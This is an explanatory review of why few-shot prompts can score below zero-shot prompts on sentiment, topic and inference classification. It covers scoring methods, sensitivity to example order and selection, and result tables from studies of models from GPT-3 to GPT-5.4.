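# Why few-shot prompts can do worse than zero-shot prompts on sentiment and classification tasks

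## Zero-shot and few-shot prompts, and how a classification answer is scored

A large language model is a program trained on a great deal of text to predict what text comes next. People use these models to classify text, for example to sort film reviews into positive and negative or news articles by topic. The text the user supplies is called the prompt. A zero-shot prompt contains the text to classify and an instruction or template, but no labelled examples. A few-shot prompt also contains a few texts with their correct labels.

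Adding examples to a prompt usually helps. *Few-shot text-based emotion detection* (2025) reports a gain on every model tested. On sentiment, topic and inference tasks, though, examples sometimes lower accuracy or make the predictions depend on which examples the user picked. The problem persists in later models. *From Specialization to Generalization* (2026), a study of hate-speech detection, omits few-shot results because its team could not write a few-shot prompt that performed as well as the zero-shot one.

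Here is one invented film review as a zero-shot prompt:

```
Classify the review as Positive or Negative.

Review: The plot drags, but the two leads are a joy to watch.
Sentiment:
```

The one-shot version adds a single labelled review:

```
Classify the review as Positive or Negative.

Review: I checked my watch every ten minutes.
Sentiment: Negative

Review: The plot drags, but the two leads are a joy to watch.
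Sentiment:
```

And the four-shot version has four:

```
Classify the review as Positive or Negative.

Review: I checked my watch every ten minutes.
Sentiment: Negative

Review: Funny, warm and over too soon.
Sentiment: Positive

Review: The script gives a fine cast nothing to do.
Sentiment: Negative

Review: A thriller that earns its ending.
Sentiment: Positive

Review: The plot drags, but the two leads are a joy to watch.
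Sentiment:
```

The labelled reviews are the examples, and the last review is the test item. "Positive" and "Negative" are the label names, the words that stand for the classes. The shot count, *k*, is the number of examples in the prompt, which is 0, 1 or 4 here. Some studies instead count *k* per class, so their "four-shot" prompts on a two-class task contain eight examples. Unlike a zero-shot prompt, a four-shot prompt requires someone to choose four reviews and put them in one of 24 possible orders.

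Zero-shot prompts also differ from one another. Dwivedi and Soni (2026), in *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?*, begin theirs with an instruction that lists the four permitted news topics and asks for the category name only. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2025), in *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models*, use a template, "Text:" followed by "Label:", with no instruction or list of labels. With this template, the label names appear in the prompt only when it includes examples, so the examples give the model information that an instruction could have given just as well.

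### What the examples change, and in which models

In-context learning is a change in a model's behaviour caused by examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights, the numerical parameters set during training. The examples affect the prediction only by changing the text it is conditioned on, and their effect does not carry over to the next prompt. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) point out in *Calibrate Before Use* that the order of the examples can matter because the model processes the prompt from left to right.

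How much an instruction alone achieves depends on the kind of model. A base model, such as GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, is trained only to predict text. Given the zero-shot prompt above, it may well produce "Positive", but it may equally continue with a second review, since many web pages contain lists of reviews. An instruction-tuned model has had further training on following instructions, and people usually use it through a chat format. An early one was FLAN, a 137-billion-parameter model trained on more than 60 language datasets rewritten as instructions. *Statement-Tuning Enables Efficient Cross-lingual Generalization in Encoder-only Models* (2025) credits that training with better zero-shot performance. Examples may therefore be the clearest way to show a base model what the user wants, while one sentence is often enough for an instruction-tuned model.

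### The recurring tasks and the measures

Five kinds of classification task come up again and again in this literature:

- SST-2, from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, consists of sentences from film reviews, each positive or negative. A harder variant, SST-5, has five grades from "very negative" to "very positive".
- Twitter sentiment tasks use short posts, usually with the labels positive, neutral and negative.
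- AG News consists of news articles on four topics: World, Sports, Business, and Science/Technology.
- TREC consists of questions in six classes, according to the kind of answer each calls for, such as a person, a place or a number.
- Natural language inference gives two passages and asks whether the second follows from the first. Some datasets have three labels (entailment, contradiction, neutral). Others, such as RTE, have two.

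Accuracy is the share of test items that the model labels correctly. Macro F1 gives every class equal weight, however common it is. For each class, precision *P* is the share of the model's answers of that class that are right, and recall *R* is the share of that class's test items that the model finds. The F1 of the class is

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

and macro F1 is the plain mean of these values over the classes. Suppose a model answers "World" to every article in an AG News test set with equal numbers of each topic. Its accuracy is 25%. For World, precision is 0.25 and recall is 1, which makes an F1 of 0.4. The other three classes score zero, so macro F1 is 0.10, or 10 on the 0-to-100 scale that many papers use. A macro F1 near 10 on AG News is therefore a sign that something has collapsed.

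This report gives differences between scores in percentage points, so a fall from 80% to 72% is eight points, although the relative fall is ten per cent.

Two studies of the same dataset can still set the model different problems. For SST-2, *Easier to Judge than to Find* (2026) uses the words "Negative" and "Positive" as label names, while *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (2026) asks for the digit 0 or 1. The choice has a price. Cook and Song (2026), in *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers*, ran eleven models on five datasets and found that replacing the label names with single-token codes such as letters cost three to six points of accuracy on average. (A token is the unit in which a model processes text, a word or a piece of one.)

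### Two ways to read an answer

A model outputs a probability for every possible next token. There are two common ways to turn these probabilities into an answer of "Positive" or "Negative".

One is to compare the probabilities of the label names. The researcher looks at the position right after "Sentiment:", reads off the probability of each label name there, and takes the largest. Zhao and colleagues scored GPT-3's classifications like this. When every label name is a single token, that is all there is to it. When a label name has several tokens, its probability is a product:

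$$P(y) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(t_i \mid \text{prompt}, t_1, \ldots, t_{i-1})$$

Each extra token multiplies a label name's probability by a number below one, which puts long names at a disadvantage. The usual remedy is length normalisation, which takes the *n*-th root of the product for a name of *n* tokens to compare labels by the geometric mean of their token probabilities.

Length normalisation can also favour the wrong label, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense showed in a small demonstration. They gave Llama 3.1 8B three labelled examples and then a glowing product review whose correct label was "very positive". By raw probability, the model chose "positive" (0.86) over "very positive" (0.13). They then added an irrelevant sixth label, the opening of *A Tale of Two Cities*, and normalised for length. That label scored highest, at 0.41, because the words of a famous sentence are nearly certain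 after the first few, which raises the average over tokens. Real label names can benefit from a milder form of this effect, since "Finance" is very likely to follow "Business &".

The other way is to let the model write text and have a program search it for a label name. Dwivedi and Soni allow up to 20 tokens and always take the most probable text. Cook and Song search for the longest label name first, because otherwise "very positive" would register as "positive". If the program finds no label, the result is a parse failure, which normally counts as a wrong answer. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026) gives a typical example, in which the model states the correct choice in a conversational sentence and a rigid rule fails to extract it.

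Comparing the probabilities of label names avoids parse failures, since one label always has the highest probability. But it also returns an answer when the model was about to write something else. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring the Wrong Question*, quoted a multiple-choice question to Qwen3-4B and asked it to forecast how many readers out of a hundred would get it right, choosing from five numbers. On 118 of 120 prompts, the most probable next token was an answer letter, because the model began by answering the quoted question. The five permitted numbers together had a median probability of about 10⁻¹⁵, but the scoring rule still rescaled their probabilities into what looked like an ordinary forecast.

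The two methods also suit different kinds of models. According to *Look at the Text* (2024), probabilities suited base models because those models followed instructions too poorly for their free text to be interpretable. Instruction-tuned models write usable text, but they may open with "Sure" or a refusal, in which case the first token is not the answer. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) reports that Llama 2 7B Chat, an instruction-tuned model from 2023, had 41.0% accuracy on a multiple-choice exam when scored on its written text and 34.9% when scored on first-token probabilities. The two methods gave different answers on about half of the questions. For the stronger Mistral 7B v0.2, the accuracy gap was under half a percentage point.

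The gap is smaller in newer models, but it remains. In Cook and Song's zero-shot tests, most models scored nearly the same from their generated text as from label probabilities when the answer was a plain label. Gemma 4 E4B, for example, got 72.8% from its text and 72.7% from length-normalised probabilities. When it had to answer in JSON, a structured data format, it got 72.5% from text but 50.8% from probabilities. Counting only the tokens where the label names diverge raised the probability score to 71.3%, so the model could still classify, and including the remaining tokens in the calculation had lowered its score.

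The measured benefit of few-shot examples depends on the scoring rule. In Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense's tests of Llama 3.1 8B on AG News, zero-shot macro F1 was 58.5 by raw label probability and 17.7 with length normalisation, which is not far above the score of a model that always predicts the same topic. Letting the model write freely and matching its text to the nearest label name gave 56.2. With five examples, raw probability gave 83.8 and length normalisation gave 85.3. The examples therefore appeared to add 25 points under the first rule and 68 under the second, for the same model and articles.

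An example can also distort the first-token answer more than the written answer. Wang and colleagues added a dummy question with the answer "C" to their prompt for opinion-survey questions. When the answer was read from the first token, Llama 2 70B Chat chose C about 85% of the time, compared with 32% under an instruction with no such example. Its written answers were spread far more evenly across the options.

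### Three meanings of "few-shot does worse"

A zero-shot prompt with fixed wording has one score on a given test set, while a few-shot prompt has a score for each choice and order of examples. "Worse" can therefore refer to different things, such as the average of the few-shot scores or the lowest of them.

The average few-shot score may be lower than the zero-shot score. To test this, a researcher draws many sets of examples, scores each, and compares the mean with the zero-shot score. If the mean is lower, the finding applies to examples in general, at least for that model, task and prompt.

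A particular set of examples may score lower than zero-shot, but this is a much weaker finding, since another draw might have scored higher. Dwivedi and Soni use one fixed example set at each shot count, so a drop in their results applies only to those sets. The choice of test items adds more chance variation. They tested on 200 articles and estimate that reliably detecting a difference of four or five points would take at least 700.

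Few-shot accuracy can also vary widely between sets of examples, with a bad worst case, even when the average is no lower than zero-shot accuracy. Zhao and colleagues tested the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 on SST-2 and measured a zero-shot accuracy of 57.2%. Over five random sets of four examples, the mean was slightly higher, at 59.1%, but the standard deviation was 10.2 points. Five numbers with that mean and standard deviation cannot all be above 57.2, so at least one set must have done worse than no examples. Someone who writes a single prompt gets the accuracy of one set, which may be far from the average.

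These are separate claims and they call for separate evidence. The rest of the text keeps them apart.

### History: how examples became the default

Few-shot prompting became the default after GPT-3 appeared in 2020. At the time, the established way to build a classifier was fine-tuning, which means training a model's weights further on labelled data for each task. In 2021, Zhao and colleagues listed three advantages of prompting over fine-tuning: rewording a prompt produced a new classifier immediately, people with no technical training could write prompts, and a single stored model could serve every task. Zero-shot prompts had the same advantages, but GPT-3 performed better with examples. Instruction tuning later improved zero-shot performance, but by then people were already in the habit of adding a few examples.

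### Five proposed explanations

Researchers have put forward five main explanations for the cases in which examples hurt:

1. The examples tilt the model towards certain label names, such as the most frequent one in the prompt or the last one, whatever the test item says.
2. A few examples are compatible with more than one task, and they can point the model to the wrong one.
3. A capable model already learned the task in training, so examples have little to add and can disturb what the instruction alone would have produced.
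4. The examples misrepresent the data, or there are so many of them that the model makes poorer use of the prompt.
5. The comparison itself is faulty, and the drop comes from the prompts, the parsing or the test set rather than from the model's ability to classify.

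## Where zero-shot prompts have beaten few-shot prompts

Few-shot prompts do better than zero-shot prompts in most of the comparisons below, sometimes by more than 40 points, and any explanation of why examples hurt has to allow for that. When few-shot prompts do worse, the gap ranges from a single test item to 39 points. On the same dataset, adding examples can raise one model's score and lower another's.

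### GPT-3 in two sizes

Zhao and colleagues ran GPT-3 at 2.7 billion and 175 billion parameters on six classification tasks: SST-2, AG News, TREC, RTE, CB (an inference task with three labels) and DBPedia (which has 14 topics). They fixed the template for each task, drew five random sets of examples at each shot count without balancing the labels, and averaged the accuracy over the five sets. The accuracies below are without contextual calibration, the correction for label bias they proposed.

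| Task | GPT-3 size | 0 shots | 1 shot | 4 shots | 8 shots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 2.7B | 57.2 | 67.3 | 59.1 | 54.0 |
| SST-2 | 175B | 71.6 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 95.6 |
| AG News | 2.7B | 44.7 | 33.0 | 43.3 | 50.8 |
| AG News | 175B | 43.9 | 62.1 | 61.0 | 79.1 |
| TREC | 2.7B | 31.0 | 24.3 | 25.8 | 29.3 |
| TREC | 175B | 47.4 | 57.7 | 60.2 | 45.6 |
| DBPedia | 2.7B | 36.0 | 25.9 | 61.0 | 72.6 |
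| DBPedia | 175B | 22.0 | 79.3 | 84.6 | 82.3 |
| CB | 2.7B | 44.6 | 33.8 | 43.5 | 43.9 |
| CB | 175B | 30.4 | 50.9 | 45.2 | 59.6 |
| RTE | 2.7B | 44.8 | 49.6 | 44.0 | 49.2 |
| RTE | 175B | 57.8 | 62.9 | 58.7 | 66.2 |

With the 2.7B model, one example raised SST-2 accuracy by ten points. Most of that gain disappeared with four examples, and with eight, mean accuracy was three points below zero-shot. The model did poorly with or without examples, given that guessing gets 50% on SST-2. The 175B model's accuracy rose from 71.6% zero-shot to 93.3% with one example and 95.6% with eight.

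Model size mattered on the other tasks too. Across six tasks and three shot counts, the small model's mean accuracy fell below its zero-shot score in 11 of 18 comparisons, and the large model's in only one, TREC at eight shots. Even that one is doubtful, because the fall from 47.4% to 45.6% is no bigger than the mean's standard error of 1.8 points, based on a standard deviation of 4.0 points across the five example sets. It is odder that the large model scored 60.2% on TREC at four shots, then fell nearly 15 points when the number of examples doubled.

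The small model's one-shot losses are on firmer ground. On AG News its accuracy fell by 11.7 points and on DBPedia by 10.1, about five standard errors in each case. But the DBPedia loss had turned into a gain of 25 points by four shots. Anyone who compared zero examples with one and stopped there would have drawn the wrong conclusion about examples on that task. (The text of the paper names SST-2 among four tasks with a one-shot drop. In the paper's own table SST-2 rises, and the fourth classification task to drop is CB.)

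### Sentiment, stance and opinion extraction

GPT-3 was a base model given a bare template. In *Sentiment Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2023) gave the May 2023 version of ChatGPT, an instruction-tuned model, a fuller zero-shot prompt that named and defined the task, listed the labels and described the output format. They tested it on 26 datasets, with up to 500 test items from each. In their few-shot prompts, *k* was the number of examples per class, and they averaged the results over three runs.

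On six sentiment datasets the texts were short enough for ten examples per class. One of these, MR, consists of film-review sentences like those of SST-2. Two others, Lap14 and Rest14, come from laptop and restaurant reviews and ask for the sentiment towards one aspect, such as the battery or the service. ChatGPT's accuracy was as follows:

| Dataset | Zero-shot | 1 per class | 5 per class | 10 per class |
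|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 89.2 | 91.6 | 90.2 | 87.5 |
| SST-2 | 93.6 | 94.9 | 95.3 | 90.9 |
| Twitter | 69.4 | 66.5 | 64.3 | 62.7 |
| SST-5 | 48.0 | 51.9 | 51.0 | 47.6 |
| Lap14 | 76.8 | 78.6 | 76.3 | 76.7 |
| Rest14 | 82.8 | 84.5 | 74.9 | 74.2 |

Compared with zero-shot prompts, one example per class raised five of the six scores, but ten per class lowered all six, though by less than half a point on SST-5 and Lap14. Twitter is the only dataset on which accuracy fell with each increase in the number of examples. On Rest14, the loss appeared at five examples per class, where the three runs had a standard deviation of 7.4 points, so some sets of examples must have been much worse than others.

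Whether examples help depends on the model as well as the dataset. On Rest14, five examples per class raised the accuracy of Flan-UL2, an open instruction-tuned model with 20 billion parameters, from 82.4% to 86.2%, while ChatGPT's accuracy fell by eight points. In stance detection, where the model decides whether a tweet is for or against something, Flan-UL2's F1 rose from 61.1 to 70.5. ChatGPT's stance score rose from 50.3 to 59.3 with one example per class but fell to 43.2 with ten. On hate speech, five examples per class lowered Flan-UL2's score from 70.8 to 64.1, while ChatGPT's barely changed.

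Examples helped most clearly on a different kind of task, in which the model has to extract every opinion in a review and write it out in a fixed structure. In the simplest version, each opinion is a pair made up of an aspect and a sentiment. The hardest version has four parts, adding the aspect's category and the words that express the opinion. An answer counts only if every part matches the annotation exactly. ChatGPT did better with examples than without on nine of ten such datasets at every shot count, and on the four-part version of one restaurant dataset, Rest16, its F1 rose from 14.0 to 40.2. The exception is the pair version of Rest16, where the published zero-shot score is 75.8. That score may well be an error, because it is over 20 points above the scores on the two sister restaurant datasets and also above the 73.2 of a smaller model that Zhang and colleagues had fine-tuned for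 the task.

Hellwig, Kruschwitz and colleagues (2025), in *Do we still need Human Annotators?*, obtained a similar gain with Gemma 2 27B, an open Google model. On four-part Rest16, F1 rose from 38.6 with no examples to 52.5 with 40, when they kept only the opinions that appeared in at least three of five outputs. None of the differences between their conditions was significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but the change was in the same direction as ChatGPT's. Examples can show a model more about extraction than about sentiment classification, because "positive" needs little explaining, while it is hard to spell out in an instruction where annotators begin and end a phrase.

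*Enhancing Sentiment Classification and Irony Detection in Large Language Models* (Schmitt, Schwerk and Lempert, 2026) found that few-shot prompting helped on three-class tweets, the opposite of the earlier ChatGPT result on Twitter. The study tested GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash on 1,000 items from each of four datasets, including a corpus of German tweets. On the tweets, few-shot prompting raised GPT-4o-mini's weighted F1 by about ten points, to 72, and Gemini's by about eight, to 61. Weighted F1 averages the F1 of the classes in proportion to their size. On SST-2, where GPT-4o-mini already did well, the gain was about two points.

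Schmitt and colleagues' choice of examples probably explains some of the contrast. They noticed that both models underused the neutral label in the zero-shot test, so they used two examples per class and added extra neutral ones. A single neutral example had already raised the share of neutral tweets that Gemini labelled correctly from 37% to 51%. They also refined the few-shot prompts over several rounds, whereas the zero-shot baseline was one simple instruction. Their result is good evidence that well-chosen examples can fix a known weakness, but weaker evidence that randomly drawn examples, like those in the ChatGPT experiments, would beat an equally refined instruction.

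### Topics and court decisions

The largest drops on a standard topic task come from Dwivedi and Soni, who tested five instruction-tuned models on 200 AG News articles. The table gives macro F1 on a scale of 0 to 100. The Llama 3.3 70B scores come from a corrected parser because the original missed many valid answers.

| Model | 0 shots | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 90.7 | 75.7 | 63.5 | 71.5 | 78.5 | 78.1 |
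| Llama 4 Scout | 87.7 | 69.5 | 82.0 | 70.4 | 74.6 | 69.5 |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 88.6 | 89.6 | 92.2 | 91.7 | 89.8 | 91.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 84.5 | 82.5 | 87.5 | 87.1 | 89.1 | 89.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.5 | 86.5 | 86.6 | 84.2 | 83.5 | 55.3 |

Llama 3.3 70B had the highest zero-shot score of the five models and the largest drop, 27 points at two shots. Its 95% confidence interval was 86.4 to 94.5 at zero-shot and 57.4 to 69.4 at two shots, and the losses at two, five and eight shots were significant in permutation tests (*p* < 0.0001). The losses are therefore unlikely to be due to chance in which articles were tested, but the tests can't rule out chance in which examples were used, since each shot count had only one example set.

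That limits what can be concluded from the shape of the curves. Dwivedi and Soni treat the fall and partial recovery of Llama 3.3 70B as a new type of behaviour, but an unlucky pair of examples at two shots would produce the same curve. Llama 4 Scout's zigzag, from 69.5 up to 82.0 and back to 70.4, seems to depend more on which examples were used than on how many. With three or fewer examples, at least one of the four topics also has no example. Still, both models scored below zero-shot at all five nonzero shot counts, which is hard to explain by one unlucky choice of examples.

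GPT-4o-mini gained 5.2 points at eight shots and Gemini Flash Lite gained 3.6 at two, but these gains were too small to be statistically significant with 200 articles. Llama 3.1 8B gained 34 points with one example but lost nearly all of that gain at eight shots.

How much of that 34-point gain is due to the example depends on the zero-shot prompt. Using raw label probabilities, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense got similar AG News scores from Llama 3.1 8B, both with no examples and with five. But Guo, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *TextReasoningBench*, got 80.9 from the instruction-tuned version with no examples. Their prompt listed the labels, required exactly one of them and specified the answer format. The studies used different test articles and settings, so the comparison is rough. Still, the few-shot scores are close while the zero-shot scores differ by nearly 30 points, so a better instruction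 might have produced most of the gain.

Llama 3.3 70B looks unusual when compared with a wider sample of models. In *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems*, Ovcharov (2026) tested 12 open-weight models on two Ukrainian tasks: sorting 204 news texts into seven topics and 196 court decisions into seven outcomes. Two models failed to give valid answers. On the news texts, adding examples to the prompt raised the other ten models' scores by 24 points on average. Nine of the ten improved, eight of them significantly. On the court decisions, the average gain was only 3.4 points.

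Llama 3.3 70B was the only model to do worse with examples on both tasks. Its accuracy fell from 58.3% to 55.9% on news and from 35.7% to 34.7% on court decisions. Qwen3 14B fell from 37.8% to 37.2% on court decisions. These losses amount to five, two and one test items, and none was significant. All were far smaller than the 27-point loss on AG News, but Ovcharov ran Llama 3.3 70B in a compressed 4-bit version, which may behave differently.

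The largest gain in the 24-point average came from Mistral 7B, which rose from 6.9% to 54.4%. Its starting score was about half what random guessing among seven topics would give. A score that low probably comes from answers in the wrong format or from repeating a wrong label, so examples could raise it a great deal without making the model better at telling the topics apart. Without Mistral 7B, the average gain is still 21 points.

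The gains on court decisions may have been small partly because the examples contained so little text. Ovcharov cut each example to 300 characters to fit short context windows, while the decisions typically run from 5,000 to 30,000 characters. *Tokenizer Fertility and Zero-Shot Performance of Foundation Models on Ukrainian Legal Text* (2026) reports worse results, with lower scores when examples were included in 12 of 21 model-task pairs.

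Examples did little for another hard task, inferring students' learning styles from their conversations with an AI tutor. *Bias and Reliability in Learning-Style Inference from Student--AI Dialogues* (2026) compares the two prompt types on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Adding examples raised GPT-4o's weighted F1 from 54 to 55 but lowered its accuracy from 58% to 56% when it had to tell active from reflective learners. On the distinction between sequential and global learners, GPT-4o got worse with examples, and Gemini, even with examples, scored below the 64.1% that a program would get by always answering with the more common style. The dialogues may contain little information about learning style, in which case a few labelled examples would not help much.

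### Frontier models from late 2025 and 2026

Examples slightly improved a strong recent model's performance on ordinary sentiment and topic tasks. In *TextReasoningBench*, Guo and colleagues compared zero-shot with four-shot prompts on GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, and on the much smaller Qwen3-8B. They used SST-2, AG News, TREC, a set of ironic and non-ironic tweets, and a set of tweets whose writers had marked them as sarcastic or not. When GPT-5.2 answered directly, the four examples raised its macro F1 on all five datasets by 0.7 to 1.0 points, including from 95.3 to 96.0 on SST-2.

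When the same model reasoned step by step before answering, examples added about three points each on irony and sarcasm, and about one point on each of the other tasks. A one-point gain could depend on which examples were chosen, but scores rose in all ten comparisons, which suggests that the examples at least did no harm.

When Qwen3-8B answered directly, four examples lowered its F1 only on TREC, from 81.8 to 78.3. They raised it from 78.3 to 86.0 on AG News and from 44.0 to 60.7 on irony. When the model reasoned step by step on the same TREC questions, examples raised its F1 from 76.0 to 85.9. TREC has six classes, so a four-shot prompt leaves at least two of them without an example.

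A newer model lost far more accuracy with a few-shot prompt on one contract-reading task. *Confidently Wrong* (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, 2026) used LegalBench, a public collection of legal reasoning tasks that comes with its own few-shot prompts of five or six examples. In one task, the model must decide whether a contract clause contains a promise not to sue. About half of the correct answers are "yes", but with the standard few-shot prompt, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 answered "yes" to 98.7% of the 154 clauses and got 53.9% right. Given only the rule, the clause and a request to answer yes or no, it answered "yes" to 45.5% and got 92.9% right.

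Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 96.1% and 96.8% with the few-shot prompt that had lowered GPT-5.4's score. GPT-5.4 also did badly with the standard prompts on four other LegalBench classification tasks, scoring 36.4% to 66.9%. On three tasks that involved applying a rule with several conditions, it scored 85.1% to 96.0% with the same kind of few-shot prompt.

Simpson and colleagues retested only the promise-not-to-sue task without examples, so the cause of the other four low scores is unproven. They also rewrote the prompt rather than just removing its examples, so the new wording may have contributed to the recovery. Their company sells a system that competes with language models on this kind of task, although the zero-shot result favoured GPT-5.4. The 39-point difference remains despite these caveats, but there is no sentiment result for GPT-5.4 to compare with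 GPT-5.2's small gains, and those gains may not carry over to newer models.

### The scores side by side

The table below shows both losses and gains from each line of work. The number after "at" is the total number of examples in the prompt. Some studies report accuracy and others F1, so changes within a row are more meaningful than comparisons between rows.

| Task | Model | Zero-shot score | Few-shot score | Study |
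|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | GPT-3 2.7B | 57.2 | 54.0 at 8 | Zhao and colleagues |
| SST-2 | GPT-3 175B | 71.6 | 95.6 at 8 | Zhao and colleagues |
| TREC | GPT-3 175B | 47.4 | 45.6 at 8 | Zhao and colleagues |
| Twitter sentiment | ChatGPT | 69.4 | 62.7 at 30 | Zhang and colleagues |
| Rest14 aspect sentiment | ChatGPT | 82.8 | 74.2 at 30 | Zhang and colleagues |
| Stance detection | Flan-UL2 | 61.1 | 70.5 at 15 | Zhang and colleagues |
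| Four-part opinions, Rest16 | Gemma 2 27B | 38.6 | 52.5 at 40 | Hellwig and colleagues |
| German tweet sentiment | GPT-4o-mini | about 63 | 72 | Schmitt and colleagues |
| AG News | Llama 3.3 70B | 90.7 | 63.5 at 2 | Dwivedi and Soni |
| AG News | Llama 4 Scout | 87.7 | 82.0 at 2 | Dwivedi and Soni |
| AG News | GPT-4o-mini | 84.5 | 89.7 at 8 | Dwivedi and Soni |
| Ukrainian news topics | Mean of ten models | 40.1 | 64.1 | Ovcharov |
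| Ukrainian court outcomes | Mean of ten models | 31.8 | 35.3 | Ovcharov |
| SST-2 | GPT-5.2 | 95.3 | 96.0 at 4 | Guo and colleagues |
| TREC | Qwen3-8B | 81.8 | 78.3 at 4 | Guo and colleagues |
| Promise not to sue | GPT-5.4 | 92.9 | 53.9 at 5 or 6 | Simpson and colleagues |

The large gains from adding examples mostly occur where zero-shot scores are low, and the largest losses occur where they are high. This is partly because a model that scores 95 without examples can gain at most five points from them but can lose far more. Models with high zero-shot scores would therefore account for most of the large losses even if examples were equally likely to help or hurt. But a low zero-shot score does not guarantee a gain. The 2.7B GPT-3 scored 31.0% on TREC and 44.6% on CB without examples, and its mean accuracy with examples was lower at every shot count.

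The size of the loss also varied with how the researchers chose the examples. Where they averaged over several runs or random draws, no mean fell more than 12 points below zero-shot, apart from the suspect Rest16 figure. The drops of 27 points for Llama 3.3 70B and 39 points for GPT-5.4 each come from one fixed set of examples. These results show that a particular few-shot prompt can greatly reduce a capable model's accuracy, but not how the same model would do with a different set of examples.

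## How much few-shot predictions change with the choice and order of examples

Few-shot prompts are reliable if accuracy changes little when someone swaps the examples, reorders them or rewrites the template, keeping the model and test items the same. Average accuracy doesn't measure this, because two models can both average 80% even if one scores between 78% and 82% with every prompt and the other scores anywhere from 55% to 95% depending on the prompt.

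### Four reviews in 24 orders

Zhao and colleagues drew ten sets of four SST-2 examples, kept the template fixed and tested the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 on all 24 orders of each set. Reordering the same four examples could move accuracy from 54.3%, little better than guessing, to 93.4%, close to the best systems of the time. The model's zero-shot accuracy was 57.2%, so the same examples could lower accuracy slightly or raise it by about 36 points, depending on their order.

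Two examples are enough to produce the effect. One of their prompts began like this (both reviews are shortened):

```
Review: the whole thing's fairly lame [...]
Answer: Negative

Review: this quiet, introspective and entertaining independent [...]
Answer: Positive
```

Accuracy was 88.5% when the negative review came first and 51.3% when the positive review came first, although both prompts contained the same information. The main suspected cause is a bias toward predicting labels that appear late in the prompt.

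Zhao and colleagues picked that pair to illustrate the problem, so it is not typical. The standard deviation over five random sets of four examples is a fairer guide, and for this model it was 10.2 points. For the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, it was only 3.3 points on the film reviews in SST-2, but 10.9 on AG News and, on two inference tasks, 11.9 (RTE) and 19.4 (CB).

Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, found the same sensitivity to order in GPT-2 and GPT-3 models from 0.1 to 175 billion parameters. Even with two positive and two negative SST-2 examples, some orders scored over 85% and others about 50%, so balancing the labels does not solve the problem. The 175B model again looked stable on SST-2, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, but the figure was 7.3 on Subj, which involves sorting sentences into subjective and objective.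 Cost limited the tests of that model to two example sets, in 12 orders each. With GPT-2, adding examples raised accuracy but left a large spread between orders.

An example order that worked well for one model did not work well for another. One order gave 88.7% accuracy on the 1.5B-parameter GPT-2 and 51.6% on the 0.8B-parameter version. When Lu and colleagues ranked all 24 orders by accuracy, the rankings for the 2.7B and 175B GPT-3 models were almost uncorrelated (0.05). They also compared the six possible patterns of two positive and two negative labels and found none that worked well across models, so a user can't rely on a rule such as "end with a positive example".

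### The template matters too, with or without examples

Zhao and colleagues wrote 14 more templates for SST-2, for a total of 15. One includes a question about the review, another imitates an encyclopedia page that quotes a critic, and in a third the writer tells a friend whether the film deserves 0 or 5 stars. They tested ten of the templates with several sets of four examples. Some templates had higher average accuracy, but accuracy varied widely between example sets with all ten.

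Zero-shot prompts can be just as sensitive to their template. Lim and Lim (2025), in *The Atomic Instruction Gap*, tested 20 instruction-tuned models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and changed only the symbols in front of the four options. Mean zero-shot accuracy was 63.1% with 1/2/3/4, 42.2% with A/B/C/D and 32.6% with Roman numerals.

Much of that gap comes from the form of the answers. Lim and Lim accepted an answer only if it matched the right symbol exactly, and the 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-3 scored 64.4% with numbers and 0.03% with letters. Random guessing would score 25%, so the model must have been writing answers in some other form. Stronger models were less affected, with Qwen 32B's scores staying within 1.2 points across the three sets of symbols.

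Adding three examples in the required format brought no significant improvement on average, but some scores rose or fell sharply. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model gained 26.6 points with letters and lost 13.6 with numbers.

### How far the spread has shrunk

The best recent measurement comes from Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Order Matters*. They took ten sets of examples, with two examples per class, and tried each set in the same ten orders on 500 test items. (To give "the same order" a meaning for different texts, they first sorted each set by label and then alphabetically.) If $a_{ij}$ is the accuracy of set *i* in order *j*, their two measures are

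$$\text{order sensitivity} = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} \operatorname{SD}_j(a_{ij}), \qquad \text{selection sensitivity} = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{j=1}^{10} \operatorname{SD}_i(a_{ij})$$

Order sensitivity is the standard deviation over different orders of one set of examples, averaged over the sets. Selection sensitivity is the standard deviation over different sets in one order, averaged over the orders. Across 15 models and a mix of classification and reasoning tasks, reordering the examples mattered nearly as much as replacing them, with order sensitivity averaging 2.0 points and selection sensitivity 2.3.

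The averages hide big differences between models, as these results in percentage points show:

| Model | AG News: new order | AG News: new examples | DBPedia: new order | DBPedia: new examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 5.3 | 6.9 | 1.9 | 3.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 1.0 | 1.4 | 8.8 | 13.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| GPT-5-nano | 3.8 | 3.0 | 6.1 | 4.8 |

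Instruction tuning does not guarantee stability. Qwen2.5 7B, a base model, was steadier than GPT-5-nano on both datasets. The Llama model was among the steadiest on AG News but by far the least steady on DBPedia, where it averaged only 32.6%. A 1-billion-parameter model from the same family averaged 63.9% there, so the larger model probably had a specific problem with that prompt.

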